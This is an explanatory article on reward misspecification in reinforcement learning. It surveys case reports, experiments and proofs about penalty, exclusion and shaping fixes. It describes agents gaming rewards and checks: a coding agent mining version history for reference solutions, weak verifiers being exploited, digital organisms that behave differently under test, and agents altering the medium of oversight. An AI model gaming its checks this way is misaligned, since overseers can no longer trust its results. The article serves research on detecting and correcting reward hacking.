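# Reward misspecification in agents that exploit invalid data, and how far penalty terms can correct it

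## Rewards, invalid states and penalties explained

Reward misspecification is a fault in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score. The fault occurs when the score departs from what the designer wants, so that the best way to raise it is not the best way to do the job. In one form, the system earns points for invalid data, such as readings from a blocked sensor or a program that passes its tests without working, and training can then steer it towards producing such data. Designers often respond by adding a penalty, which subtracts points for the offending behaviour, and sometimes remove the penalty when it misfires. Proofs, experiments and reports from working systems now provide evidence on how much of the fault either step corrects.

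### Agents, rewards and objectives

Researchers call the learner an agent, and everything it acts on its environment. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a single number that the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes as an indication of how well the agent is performing. A policy is the rule, learned in training, by which the agent chooses its actions; it usually assigns a probability to each action. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run. Most definitions shrink later rewards by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

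G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Training searches for a policy with a high expected return, and the designer's reasons for choosing those numbers play no part in the search.

The true objective is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down or can measure it. The proxy reward is what the training program computes in place of the true objective. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) explain in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that designers use proxies because they are easier to measure or optimise. For example, the operators of a recommender system may care about their users' well-being but can only count clicks and watch time. Some proxies are formulas that a designer writes by hand, and others are models fitted to human judgements, which *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) notes can be noisy and inconsistent.

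A proxy reward can be incomplete and still do no damage. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) imagine a household robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen, any set of clean rooms that scores higher than another under the proxy is worth at least as much to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 point and cleaning the other two rooms scores nothing, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. A robot with time for only one of these plans will clean the attic. Skalse and colleagues base their formal definition of hackability on such reversals of the owner's preferences.

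Reward misspecification occurs when the policy that is best for the proxy reward is not best for the true objective. Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward while failing the true objective. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) defines it as gaining high reward by exploiting misspecification. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call the same behaviour *specification gaming*, which is also the title of their work, and they count both the reward and the training environment as part of the specification.

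Pan and colleagues sort the mismatches into three types, with road traffic as their example. A city may want short commutes and low emissions. Its proxy might include both but give emissions too little weight, which they call misweighting. It might measure the same concept with a different quantity, such as average speed instead of commute time, which they call an ontological error. Or it might monitor speed only on highways, which is an error of scope, and so push congestion onto local streets.

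### Invalid states and records

An invalid state or record is a situation, measurement or output that the proxy reward scores but the designer would refuse to score on seeing it. Poor performance alone does not make a case invalid. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for actions in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*. They count an action as valid when its preconditions hold and it causes no catastrophe, though many valid actions are still bad choices. Descending a staircase, for instance, requires the agent to be standing on one. For states and records, the distinction can be less clear. One boat-racing agent circled for points and never finished the race, but it stayed within the rules of the game.

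Invalid cases have three main sources. One is a simulator that permits impossible states. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They attribute this to a false assumption about the simulated physics and warn that a real traffic system could rest on false assumptions about its own software. Pan and colleagues found a similar fault in the Atari game Riverraid, where they rewarded agents for keeping a plane alive while shooting as little as possible. Some agents triggered a bug that halts the plane at the start of the level while the simulator keeps running.

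Another source is a sensor reading that no longer reflects what it is meant to measure. An agent can confirm the state of a room only through imperfect sensors, so designers tend to base rewards on the sensor readings. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the hypothetical case of a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and closes its eyes. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical house robot that stands in the shower because the water short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading.

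The remaining source is an output that passes a check without meeting its purpose. Usually the check is run by a verifier, the program that decides whether an output earns the reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports an experiment with a deliberately weak verifier. A language model had to convert six digits into a string of twelve using a rule table, but the verifier checked only the last pair, so an answer with a wrong beginning and a right ending received the same reward as a correct one. In *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), a coding agent in training searched a project's version history for the commit that held the reference solution. Code obtained that way may well be correct, but the exercise was meant to train problem-solving.

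These sources overlap in practice. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) groups rewritten tests, exploited logs and misleading camera angles together because in each case the agent alters the medium through which people oversee it.

### A robot with a covered lens

In a hypothetical example, a robot takes readings through a lens and earns 1 point for each reading it logs. A valid reading takes two steps, one to aim and one to record. With the lens covered, the robot has nothing to aim at, so a reading takes only one step. Over 100 steps, the valid policy earns 50 points and produces 50 usable readings, while the invalid policy earns 100 points and produces no usable readings.

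The same holds when the robot mixes the two. If it spends a fraction q of its steps on covered readings, it earns 0.5 + 0.5q points and delivers 0.5(1 − q) valid readings per step. Each step switched from valid to covered readings adds half a point and removes half a valid reading, so training that keeps raising the proxy reward ends at q = 1.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* measures such errors by taking the size of the gap between proxy and true reward at each state and action, then averaging it over the states and actions the policy visits. Here the gap is 1 point for every reading taken with the lens covered and 0 for every valid one. A policy that never covers the lens therefore has an average gap of 0, even under the same faulty scoring rule.

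### Penalties for conduct and for distance

The designer can add a penalty, remove one, exclude the invalid cases, or rewrite what earns reward. Each change requires different information.

The obvious penalty is a deduction for every reading the robot takes with its lens covered, large enough that valid readings earn more reward. This is a conduct penalty, which subtracts reward when a detector flags a particular behaviour. The designer must be able to describe the behaviour, detect it and judge how much reward it earns. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) gives a simple example in which a grading model flags circular reasoning and the training program deducts 0.3 if the answer also fails to reach the exact solution.

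Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, automate the search for behaviours to penalise. A language model periodically reads the outputs of a training run and writes penalties for undesirable behaviours that the reward seems to favour. A second component, the judge, applies these penalties to every output. The designer no longer has to foresee each fault, but some part of the system still has to detect it.

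A distance penalty works without a list of faults. It subtracts reward for moving away from a reference policy, a trusted starting policy to which the designer compares the trained one. In its usual form, training maximises

expected proxy reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy in training, π_ref is the reference policy and β sets the weight of the penalty. KL divergence is a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In language-model training the reference is usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, frozen in that condition, as *BFS-PO* (2026) describes.

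Suppose the reference robot covers its lens 5% of the time and the trained robot does so 95% of the time. The divergence per choice is 0.95 ln(0.95/0.05) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.95), or about 2.65 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A robot that increased its use of a better aiming method from 5% to 95% would receive the same penalty, because the penalty depends on how far behaviour has moved, whether the change is good or bad.

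*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the states and actions that some base policy visits. Heavy optimisation can take the agent to states and actions where that correlation breaks down, which is the reason for penalising distance from a reference policy. The penalty therefore needs a reference policy whose behaviour is worth staying near. It would do little for a robot whose reference policy already covered its camera lens half the time.

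### Removing, excluding and rewriting

Penalties can also be applied by mistake. If the robot's detector mistakes dim rooms for a covered lens, the robot is penalised for working properly, and the designer may decide to remove the penalty. That restores the original reward, under which covering the lens earns twice as much reward as working properly. A designer who removes a penalty therefore needs to know what behaviour it was suppressing and whether the reward is sound without it.

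*DAPO* (2025), a system for training language models to reason at length, omits the KL penalty. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) explains that this is because divergence from the initial model is acceptable in reasoning training. That judgement concerns the reference policy and doesn't address whether the reward stays reliable under the extra optimisation. *DAPO* also reports that a conduct penalty, a deduction for answers over the length limit, can punish sound reasoning merely for being long.

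Exclusion removes the invalid case. The designer can block the action, for instance by locking the lens cap open. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, show how to do this in software. A neural network gives each action a score and turns the scores into probabilities. Four actions with equal scores each have a probability of 0.25. If the program replaces an invalid action's score with a huge negative number, that action's probability falls to practically zero and the other three rise to about 0.33. The blocked action also drops out of the learning update. Under an invalid-action penalty, the agent can still take the action but loses points afterwards. Blocking requires a correct test of validity at every step, and Zabounidis and colleagues point out that many systems have no such test after training.

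The designer can instead discard the record, either by scoring it 0 or by deleting it from the training data. If a covered reading stays in the data with a score of 0, the invalid policy earns nothing per step and the valid policy does better, at 0.5. If the program deletes covered readings, training does not discourage them. Research on overlong answers supports this. *VL Norm* (2025) found that filtering such answers out of the update produced the longest responses of the methods it compared, probably because they were no longer penalised. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that filtering helped early in training, when the limit was about 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), but that penalising worked better in the last stage, when the limit was about 32,000.

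Designers can often choose whether to exclude an invalid state or penalise it. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe agents learning to fight battles in StarCraft II that ran out of the area in which they had control. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought for them. The designers changed the boundary rules to stop the takeover, though they could have penalised it. As a general guide, Dharna and colleagues recommend revising the reward when the scoring is at fault and repairing the environment when it fails to enforce a constraint, but they note that the distinction is fuzzy.

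Even if every covered reading were excluded, the robot could aim at the same wall 50 times. Each reading would be valid, but the set would be worthless to a designer who wanted a map of the building. Rewriting the reward to target the map requires a measurable statement of the true objective and a way to check it. Krakovna and colleagues describe a reward that specified its objective incompletely. An agent that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over. A fuller specification would also require the red block to be upright and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue one.

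An agent cannot tell from its rewards alone which of them are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a robot that receives a high reward in the shower. That reward may come from a broken sensor, but if the robot bakes cakes instead, the reward for cakes might be the corrupt one and the shower reward genuine. Both explanations fit the same observed rewards, so the robot needs other evidence, such as a set of states that the designers have checked and know to be safe.

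### Kinds of evidence

Case reports show that a failure can happen, and often describe how the designers tried to fix it. Dharna and colleagues gathered 26 of them, including 16 newly documented cases told by the researchers involved. Because they looked for surprising behaviour, their collection can't be used to estimate how often such failures occur.

Proofs apply to every policy that meets their assumptions, including policies nobody has trained, but their conclusions can be weaker than they sound. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that knowing a pair of rewards is hackable is not enough to determine whether the trained policy does good or harm. Skalse and colleagues call their own definitions conservative.

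Controlled experiments can show what a penalty caused if the experimenters hold everything else fixed. Pan and colleagues, for example, trained agents on nine faulty proxies in four simulated settings and then scored the agents by the true reward. This requires writing down the true reward, which is easier in a simulator than in most practical work. Other experiments use learned rewards, coding tasks, or agents that generate their own training data. Surveys of reward functions show how designers write rewards and how often they use penalties, but they include no trained agents whose behaviour can be checked.

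Laboratories' reports describe the largest systems, but they usually lack a matching run without the penalty, and the laboratories choose what to publish. Their figures are also hard to compare. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark on which the language model DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6%, while R1-Zero, a related model with further reinforcement learning, had a rate of 13.9%. The paper treats the difference as suggestive evidence about one model family and advises against combining different mechanisms of reward hacking into one rate. It says a defensible report gives the number of independent runs, the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit, what opportunity the agent had to inspect the tests, and whether the behaviour persists after the loophole is closed.

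## Case reports of agents that found invalid states and records

Designers encountered this problem in digital evolution well before deep reinforcement learning. A digital evolution program copies candidate solutions with random changes and favours the copies that score best on a fitness function, a formula that serves as the reward. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories of surprising results, chosen from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits". Most such stories had passed between researchers by word of mouth, which the organisers call prone to error. Nobody counted the projects in which evolution behaved as expected, so this collection cannot give a failure rate either.

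### Early cases from digital evolution

In 1997 Robert Feldt used evolution to write control software for braking aircraft on a carrier deck. An arriving aircraft hooks a cable, and the software sets the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. Programs scored well if they put little mechanical stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but near-perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

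The simulator stored each force as a number of limited size, and a force too large to fit was recorded as zero. A program that braked violently enough could therefore register no force and earn a perfect score. Once random variation had produced one such program, selection favoured its descendants over every program that braked gently. A heavier penalty for force would not have helped, because the simulator would have computed it from the same faulty number. Lehman and colleagues do not report a fix, but they say the episode led Feldt to propose using evolution to find software bugs.

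William Punch and a group of physicists used evolutionary search to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search placed all the atoms at the same point in space, which the physicists' energy model allowed. The physicists patched the model to forbid this, but the next search found another very low-energy arrangement that broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

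Charles Ofria had to repair his system twice because the first repair did not hold. He was studying digital organisms, programs that copy themselves and compete to survive. Organisms that performed certain tasks ran faster and so multiplied faster. Ofria wanted to stop them from gaining speed so that he could study how they coped with frequent mutations. His system therefore paused at every mutation, measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

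Copying rates held steady at first, then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and organisms had evolved to stop copying when those inputs appeared. This required no planning, because a mutant that copied quickly in ordinary conditions but stalled in the test survived, and its descendants spread.

Ofria changed the test so that its inputs varied in the same way as those of the normal environment. This slowed the problem but didn't stop it, because some organisms now performed the tasks that increased their speed only part of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and the survivors copied faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting, as the system ran, any organism that would otherwise have copied faster than its ancestors.

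Raising the penalty could not have fixed either failure, because deletion is already about as severe as a penalty can be. The weakness was in the detector, which judged each mutant on a separate trial. A mutant's behavior in that trial poorly predicted its later behavior.

### A boat race scored by its targets

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case from reinforcement learning, which involves the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course but does not directly reward progress around it. OpenAI used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race.

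The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored about 20% more on average than human players. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, and the agent could keep scoring from these targets for as long as the game lasted, with no scoring advantage to leaving the lagoon.

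Every record in this case was accurate, since the boat did hit the targets. The case is therefore a weaker example of invalid data than the overflow, and harder to correct with a penalty. A deduction for crashing, for instance, could have produced a boat that circled more carefully. Dharna and colleagues point out that the agent would probably not have learned to circle without the lagoon.

OpenAI suggested three remedies but did not test them in this account: imitating human players, asking people to rate the agent's runs, and inferring a reward from many similar games. It also warned that an agent using the third remedy might learn from racing games that driving off the road usually brings only a small penalty, then apply that penalty in a setting where leaving the road is dangerous.

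### Hide-and-seek with a boundary penalty

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes hide-and-seek experiments that included a penalty in their design. Two teams played in a simulated space with boxes, ramps and walls. At each step the hiders gained 1 point if all of them were hidden and lost 1 point if a seeker could see any of them, while the seekers received the opposite. During the first 40% of each game the seekers could not move and nobody scored. Any agent that strayed too far outside an 18-metre square received −10, ten times the size of the ordinary reward for a step.

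The designers added the penalty because, without it, some hiders learned to pick up a box and run away with it for ever. Accounts differ on how common this was. The technology publisher Packt, summarising the company's findings, says that it happened "in rare cases", whereas Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders would always win this way. They say the designers also put up walls around the playing area.

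With the agents confined, hiders learned to build forts after about 25 million games, and seekers learned to climb in with ramps after another 75 million. About 10 million games later, hiders began locking the ramps at the edge of the area. Baker and colleagues expected no further strategies, but by 380 million games the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the hiders' fort.

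This "box surfing" was possible because agents moved by applying a force to themselves, and the simulator allowed this whether or not they were touching the ground. An agent that stood on a box and gripped it could therefore push the box along. Hiders also forced ramps out through the walls of the playing area by pushing them into a corner at the right angle. The boundary penalty did not apply to either trick because it depended only on an agent's position. OpenAI remarked that agents quite often exploit an environment or its physics in unintended ways.

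The designers left box surfing in place, and the hiders responded by locking every box before building. But teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to do this, and the hiders' average reward kept falling. Baker and colleagues list box surfing both among the unwanted exploits and among the six stages of strategy in their main result, so whether it was invalid depended partly on what they wanted from the experiment.

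The same work compares several versions of a penalty, which is rare in case reports. In a variant of the game, three hiders had to protect 50 pieces of food from two seekers. The designers deducted 1 point from hiders who went too close to the outer walls after the preparation phase, hoping the hiders would stay near the food and build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders pushed the immobile seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and boxed them in. The designers then changed the penalty.

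| Penalty for being near the wall | Training samples before the trap emerged | What the hiders did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 billion | One hider stayed inside the trap with the seekers |
| After the preparation phase | 70 billion | All the hiders got out before closing the trap |
| Throughout the game | 140 billion | Hiders stayed near the centre and pushed the seekers with a long box |

The hiders trapped the seekers every time, but the penalty changed how they did this and how long they took to learn it. The case shows agents adapting to a penalty on position while keeping the strategy it made less convenient. It doesn't involve invalid data, because trapping the seekers broke no rule and protected the food.

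### Recent cases and their repairs

Dharna and colleagues classify the boat race as a case of flawed reward and hide-and-seek as a case of an under-constrained environment. They concede that hide-and-seek could fit either group, because its designers changed both the reward and the playing area. Their 2026 catalogue includes several other cases in which the choice of repair mattered.

In StarCraft II, designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units. Some units had shields that grew back, so the agents avoided destroying them, let the shields recover and damaged them again. Peter Whidden met a comparable flaw in 2024 while training an agent to play Pokémon Red. To encourage exploration, the agent was rewarded for any screen that differed enough from those already stored. Moving water, flowers and characters in the first town kept producing new screens, so the agent stayed to watch them.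 Whidden raised the threshold for counting a screen as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map. This corrected the novelty test without adding a penalty for standing still, but Dharna and colleagues warn that an agent with a more abstract view of the screen might find other endless sources of novelty.

Minecraft agents could earn reward from an invalid inventory record. If an agent clicked an item in the recipe book and closed the inventory at the right moment, the item appeared in the inventory without being crafted. The item was unusable and required no materials, but the reward function counted it as obtained. An agent that had first learned from a broad collection of human play exploited this glitch and failed to progress even to a wooden pickaxe. Another agent, whose earlier training had concentrated on the opening minutes of human games, did not exploit it. The researchers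 thought that this second agent had a stronger habit of crafting properly, which suggests that a good starting policy can sometimes keep an agent from learning to exploit a faulty reward.

In the dungeon game NetHack, an agent appeared to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down, in 40% of attempts. It had actually stayed on the first level and eaten a monster that causes hallucinations. Every other monster then changed its appearance at random, and when one beside the agent looked like the Oracle, the success check passed. Earlier learning methods had not found this fault, and the researchers suspected that their agent found it because it explored more effectively. If so, a check that worked for weaker agents may still fail for a stronger one. Coding agents test software checks in a similar way.

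Excluding an unwanted action worked in an experiment on a fusion reactor. A controller trained by reinforcement learning kept the plasma stable for two seconds, partly by using magnetic coils that engineers had installed for another purpose. This put heavy mechanical strain on the machine, and the physicists asked the team not to do it again. The repair was simple because the physicists could name exactly what they wanted to forbid. The team removed those coils from the controller's available actions and retrained it, and the new controller succeeded without them.

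The designers in these accounts did not train matching agents with different repairs, so we cannot tell whether a penalty would have worked as well. Small artificial tests such as the AI Safety Gridworlds make that comparison easier. Details can also change when the accounts are retold. Dharna and colleagues say that the StarCraft II agents first ran out of the simulator's area of control after designers had patched the shield exploit, but the researcher they quote places this in the first experiments without additional shaping rewards.

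### Blank fields in an activity log

*The Fly That Stopped* (Moutesidis, 2026) describes a more recent case, concerning bookkeeping, in a program that tests websites for faults with a fixed budget of actions. A scheduler chooses each action, which applies one tool, usually to one web address (URL). The reward included a novelty bonus, which should have discouraged the scheduler from wasting its budget on repeats.

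Moutesidis compared five schedulers on practice sites. Two followed fixed priorities. One was a contextual bandit, a learning method that estimates which option will bring the most reward in the current situation. The other two drew on a circuit in the fly brain whose responses to familiar stimuli fade with time, and only one of these two learned from reward. Over four rounds of tests, Moutesidis found five ways in which the reward did not match what had happened.

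The first was a blank URL field, which the log recorded for tools that take some other input. The check for repeats failed on these entries, so the program earned the novelty bonus each time it reran the same tool. Two schedulers each kept rerunning one tool that failed every time. The one whose tool was logged with a blank URL scored +44.4, and the one whose tool was logged with its URL scored −8.1.

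That comparison is stronger evidence of the scoring error than of the cause of the loop. One scheduler repeated itself even though the reward counted against doing so. In the first round of tests, all three schedulers that adapted to results, including the one that ignored reward, spent at least 40% of their budget on a tool that always failed. But the learning schedulers had trained on the corrupted reward, and correcting the scores afterwards could not undo what they had learned, so Moutesidis repaired the log and reran the whole comparison.

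The repaired log revealed an error in how the reward treated wasted actions. The bandit now appeared to earn more reward than both fly-inspired schedulers. It had avoided the penalty for skipped actions by switching to a tool that ran but often failed, which the reward penalized less. It spent 14 to 21 steps per run on errors, compared with 4 to 9 for the fly-inspired schedulers. When Moutesidis rescored the same runs with skipped actions counted as neutral, the ranking reversed in every comparison between adaptive schedulers.

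Another error penalised the program for behaving properly. The program sometimes held back its own requests to avoid overloading a site, and returned an artificial error message. The reward code treated this message as a real failure of the site, so a scheduler that learned from the reward would learn to avoid the pages that the program was protecting. A marker was meant to identify these messages and make them neutral. The test software for the later experiments did not pass the marker on, although the exported results contain no reported cases of the program holding back.

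The fourth error came from a language model that added comments to the stored findings. Some of its verdicts contradicted the recorded evidence, and any reward that used those verdicts would also have been wrong. Moutesidis made the reward ignore the fields that the model could edit. A separate set of fixed rules checked the raw findings and downgraded 6.0% of them.

The fifth came from the test software. A missing component produced about 777 error entries for one tool that had never reached a website. These errors affected all five schedulers equally, but they meant that a measure of the sites partly reflected the state of the installation. Moutesidis accepted results from later rounds only after they passed checks for blank URLs and errors.

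The repairs removed most of the apparent benefit of adapting, which had come from avoiding broken tools. In the first round, the adaptive schedulers collected six times as much evidence as the fixed ones on a site that produced many errors. By the fourth round, with both known failure loops gone, the three adaptive schedulers tied with one another in all 15 comparisons, and the fixed ones had closed much of the gap. Correcting the records made the reward more accurate, but the program got no better at its main task. No scheduler captured the planted flag that marked full success in any of the 225 runs across the three larger rounds.

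Moutesidis then concentrated on the fly-inspired scheduler that did not learn from reward. It discourages repetition with a fixed penalty at the moment of choice:

penalty = 1 − exp[−0.7(E + 0.5C)]

Here E counts recent failures and C counts recent runs that found nothing, for a given page type and test type. Both counts shrink by 10% before each choice, so one failure produces a penalty of about 0.47 at the next choice, and one run without a finding produces about 0.27. The scheduler subtracts the penalty from the option's score, which gradually recovers if there are no further failures.

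In a later comparison on eight sites, this scheduler repeated itself less than a fixed-priority scheduler on six sites and tied with it on two. The largest drop was from 51 repeats to 18 in 60 steps. It did not discover more faults. The two schedulers also differed in several other ways, including a preference for untried actions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

Without reward updates, the scheduler can no longer learn from a false reward. It still uses the log to check which actions it has tried and how they turned out, so a blank URL could make an old action look new.

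## Proofs about adding, removing and correcting reward terms

In these case reports, designers fixed their rewards one fault at a time, and several fixes exposed another fault. Proofs can establish which kinds of added term can repair a reward and what a designer must know to choose one.

### Closing the gap with an added term

Adding the right term corrects any faulty reward. Write r(s, a, s′) for the true reward when the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from the identity

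r(s, a, s′) = r_proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

where g is a correction. The identity holds for every pair of rewards, because g is simply the true reward minus the proxy. For the robot with the covered lens, g is −1 for each covered reading and 0 otherwise. A penalty of 1 point, applied by a perfect detector, would therefore turn the proxy into the true reward.

The designer does not know g. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate it from people's preferences between pairs of runs, but these preferences don't fully determine it. If people prefer run A to run B but the proxy scores B higher, the designer could raise the reward for A or lower the reward for B. Their method favours lowering the reward for B, because most known cases of reward hacking involve proxies that give too much reward to something.

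When a proxy reward is never lower than the true reward, g is never positive, so penalties alone can supply it. The covered lens is an example. A proxy that leaves out something the designer wants, such as a clean kitchen, needs a positive g. Penalizing every plan that leaves the kitchen dirty would have the same effect, but with either method the designer would have to know how much a clean kitchen is worth.

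The identity also assumes that the true reward can be written as a function of individual steps. A designer who wants a map of a building values a reading of a wall only if earlier readings missed that wall. A function of s, a and s′ can express this only if the state includes a record of the earlier readings. Skalse and colleagues cite a proof that rewards of this kind cannot express every ranking of policies.

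### Terms that leave the best policy unchanged

The designer does not need g exactly, since many different rewards have the same best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a large family of them while studying reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards to guide an agent as it learns. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for each step

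F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added return is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the next subtracts it. Every later potential cancels the same way, leaving −Φ(s₀). This requires either γ below 1 and bounded potentials, or runs that always end in a state of fixed potential. The starting state does not depend on the policy, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies does not change. In lecture slides that share the paper's title, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) points out that near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal.

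Suppose the designer writes the lens penalty in this form, with a potential of −c while the lens is covered and 0 otherwise. Covering the lens reduces the robot's reward by γc. At each later step with the lens still covered, the robot receives (1 − γ)c. If the lens stays covered forever, the discounted total of these later rewards exactly offsets the loss. If the robot uncovers the lens, it recovers the rest of the loss at once. The penalty therefore doesn't change how much the robot gains by covering the lens, and removing the penalty later wouldn't change it either.

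Klassen illustrates the opposite case with a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gains 100 at its goal. The designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so each trip forward and back gains 1 point. Without discounting, never reaching the goal therefore gives the highest total reward. Subtracting 3 points for each step away from the goal turns the bonus into a potential-based term. Going forward and back then loses 2 points, as it did originally.

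Randløv and Alstrøm encountered this fault in 1998. They rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. A designer who began with the balanced pair of terms and removed the penalty, perhaps because it seemed harsh, would also end up rewarding the agent for riding in circles.

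Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any change to the reward other than adding potential-based terms or positive linear rescaling can make the best policy worse unless the designer assumes more about the environment. The course notes *Reward Shaping* say that the proof requires "complete" transition dynamics and that later work weakened this requirement. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result by characterising all the reward transformations that preserve optimal policies.

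A conduct penalty that stops the robot from covering its lens therefore has to change which policy is best, so it falls outside the family of terms that Ng and colleagues proved leave the best policy unchanged. A badly chosen penalty can change the best policy for the worse. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics already work without Ng and colleagues' guarantee, relying on simpler shaping terms that can alter the best policy.

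Potential-based terms can still affect training. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with such a term makes the same updates as an agent that lacks the term but starts with different estimates of how much reward each action will bring. Adding or removing the term may therefore change what a short training run finds, and a designer could mistake that change for a repair of the reward. With enough training, both agents approach the same best policy.

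### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Training often stops short of the best policy, so a designer might also want every improvement along the way to be a real one. Skalse and colleagues make this precise. Let J₁ and J₂ be the expected returns under two rewards. The rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

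In other words, some move that raises one return lowers the other. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

Their main result is that, over the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or give every policy the same return. Omitting a detail that changes the ranking therefore makes a proxy hackable, unless it ranks all policies equally.

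A proxy that rewarded the household robot for cleaning the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen did no harm when the robot had to follow a fixed plan, but it can do harm if the robot can act at random. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and nothing else is worth 1 point to the owner and earns 0 under the proxy. A policy that cleans the attic half the time, and otherwise does nothing, is worth 0.5 to the owner and earns 0.5 under the proxy. Training on the proxy would favour the attic policy, though the owner gets more from the kitchen policy.

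The general proof uses the same idea. A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it visits each state and takes each action there, so mixed policies fill the space between any two pure ones. If two policies have equal return under the proxy but not under the true reward, some small change to one of them makes the two rewards rank the policies in opposite orders. This problem remains when only policies close to the best proxy return are considered, or only nearly deterministic ones. Restricting the Policies to a finite set avoids it. If at least two policies in the set behave differently, there is always a useful unhackable proxy other than a copy of the true ranking.

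A penalty almost never makes a proxy safe by this standard, because it would have to correct the proxy's whole ranking of policies. Skalse and colleagues note that the standard counts even behaviour that training is very unlikely to reach, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change and earning little proxy reward for it. They conclude that designers should limit the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and should check a policy trained on a learned reward before using it.

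*Correlated Proxies* proposes a less demanding definition. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than a chosen base policy, and the proxy is hackable if its own best policy earns less true reward than the base policy. A proxy with a penalty added can pass this test and still rank many poor policies in the wrong order. The answer also depends on the base policy, and if that policy is very bad, almost any result counts as success.

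### Corrupted rewards and richer data

Skalse and colleagues compare two known rewards, but an agent in training sees only one. Everitt and colleagues model this with a corruption function, which maps the true reward in each state to the reward the agent observes. In their shower example, the function returns the maximum reward regardless of the true reward.

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" measures failure by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knew the environment from the start. Its "no free lunch" theorem states that if the true reward and the corruption can be any functions, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst possible policy.

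Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the proof pairs each possible world with a second world in which the true reward is 1 minus its original value. The corruption function in the second world reverses this change, so the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds and behaves the same way. An agent that collects 80 points of true reward over 100 steps in the first world therefore collects 20 in the second. A penalty computed from the observed rewards can't help, because it would also be the same in both worlds.

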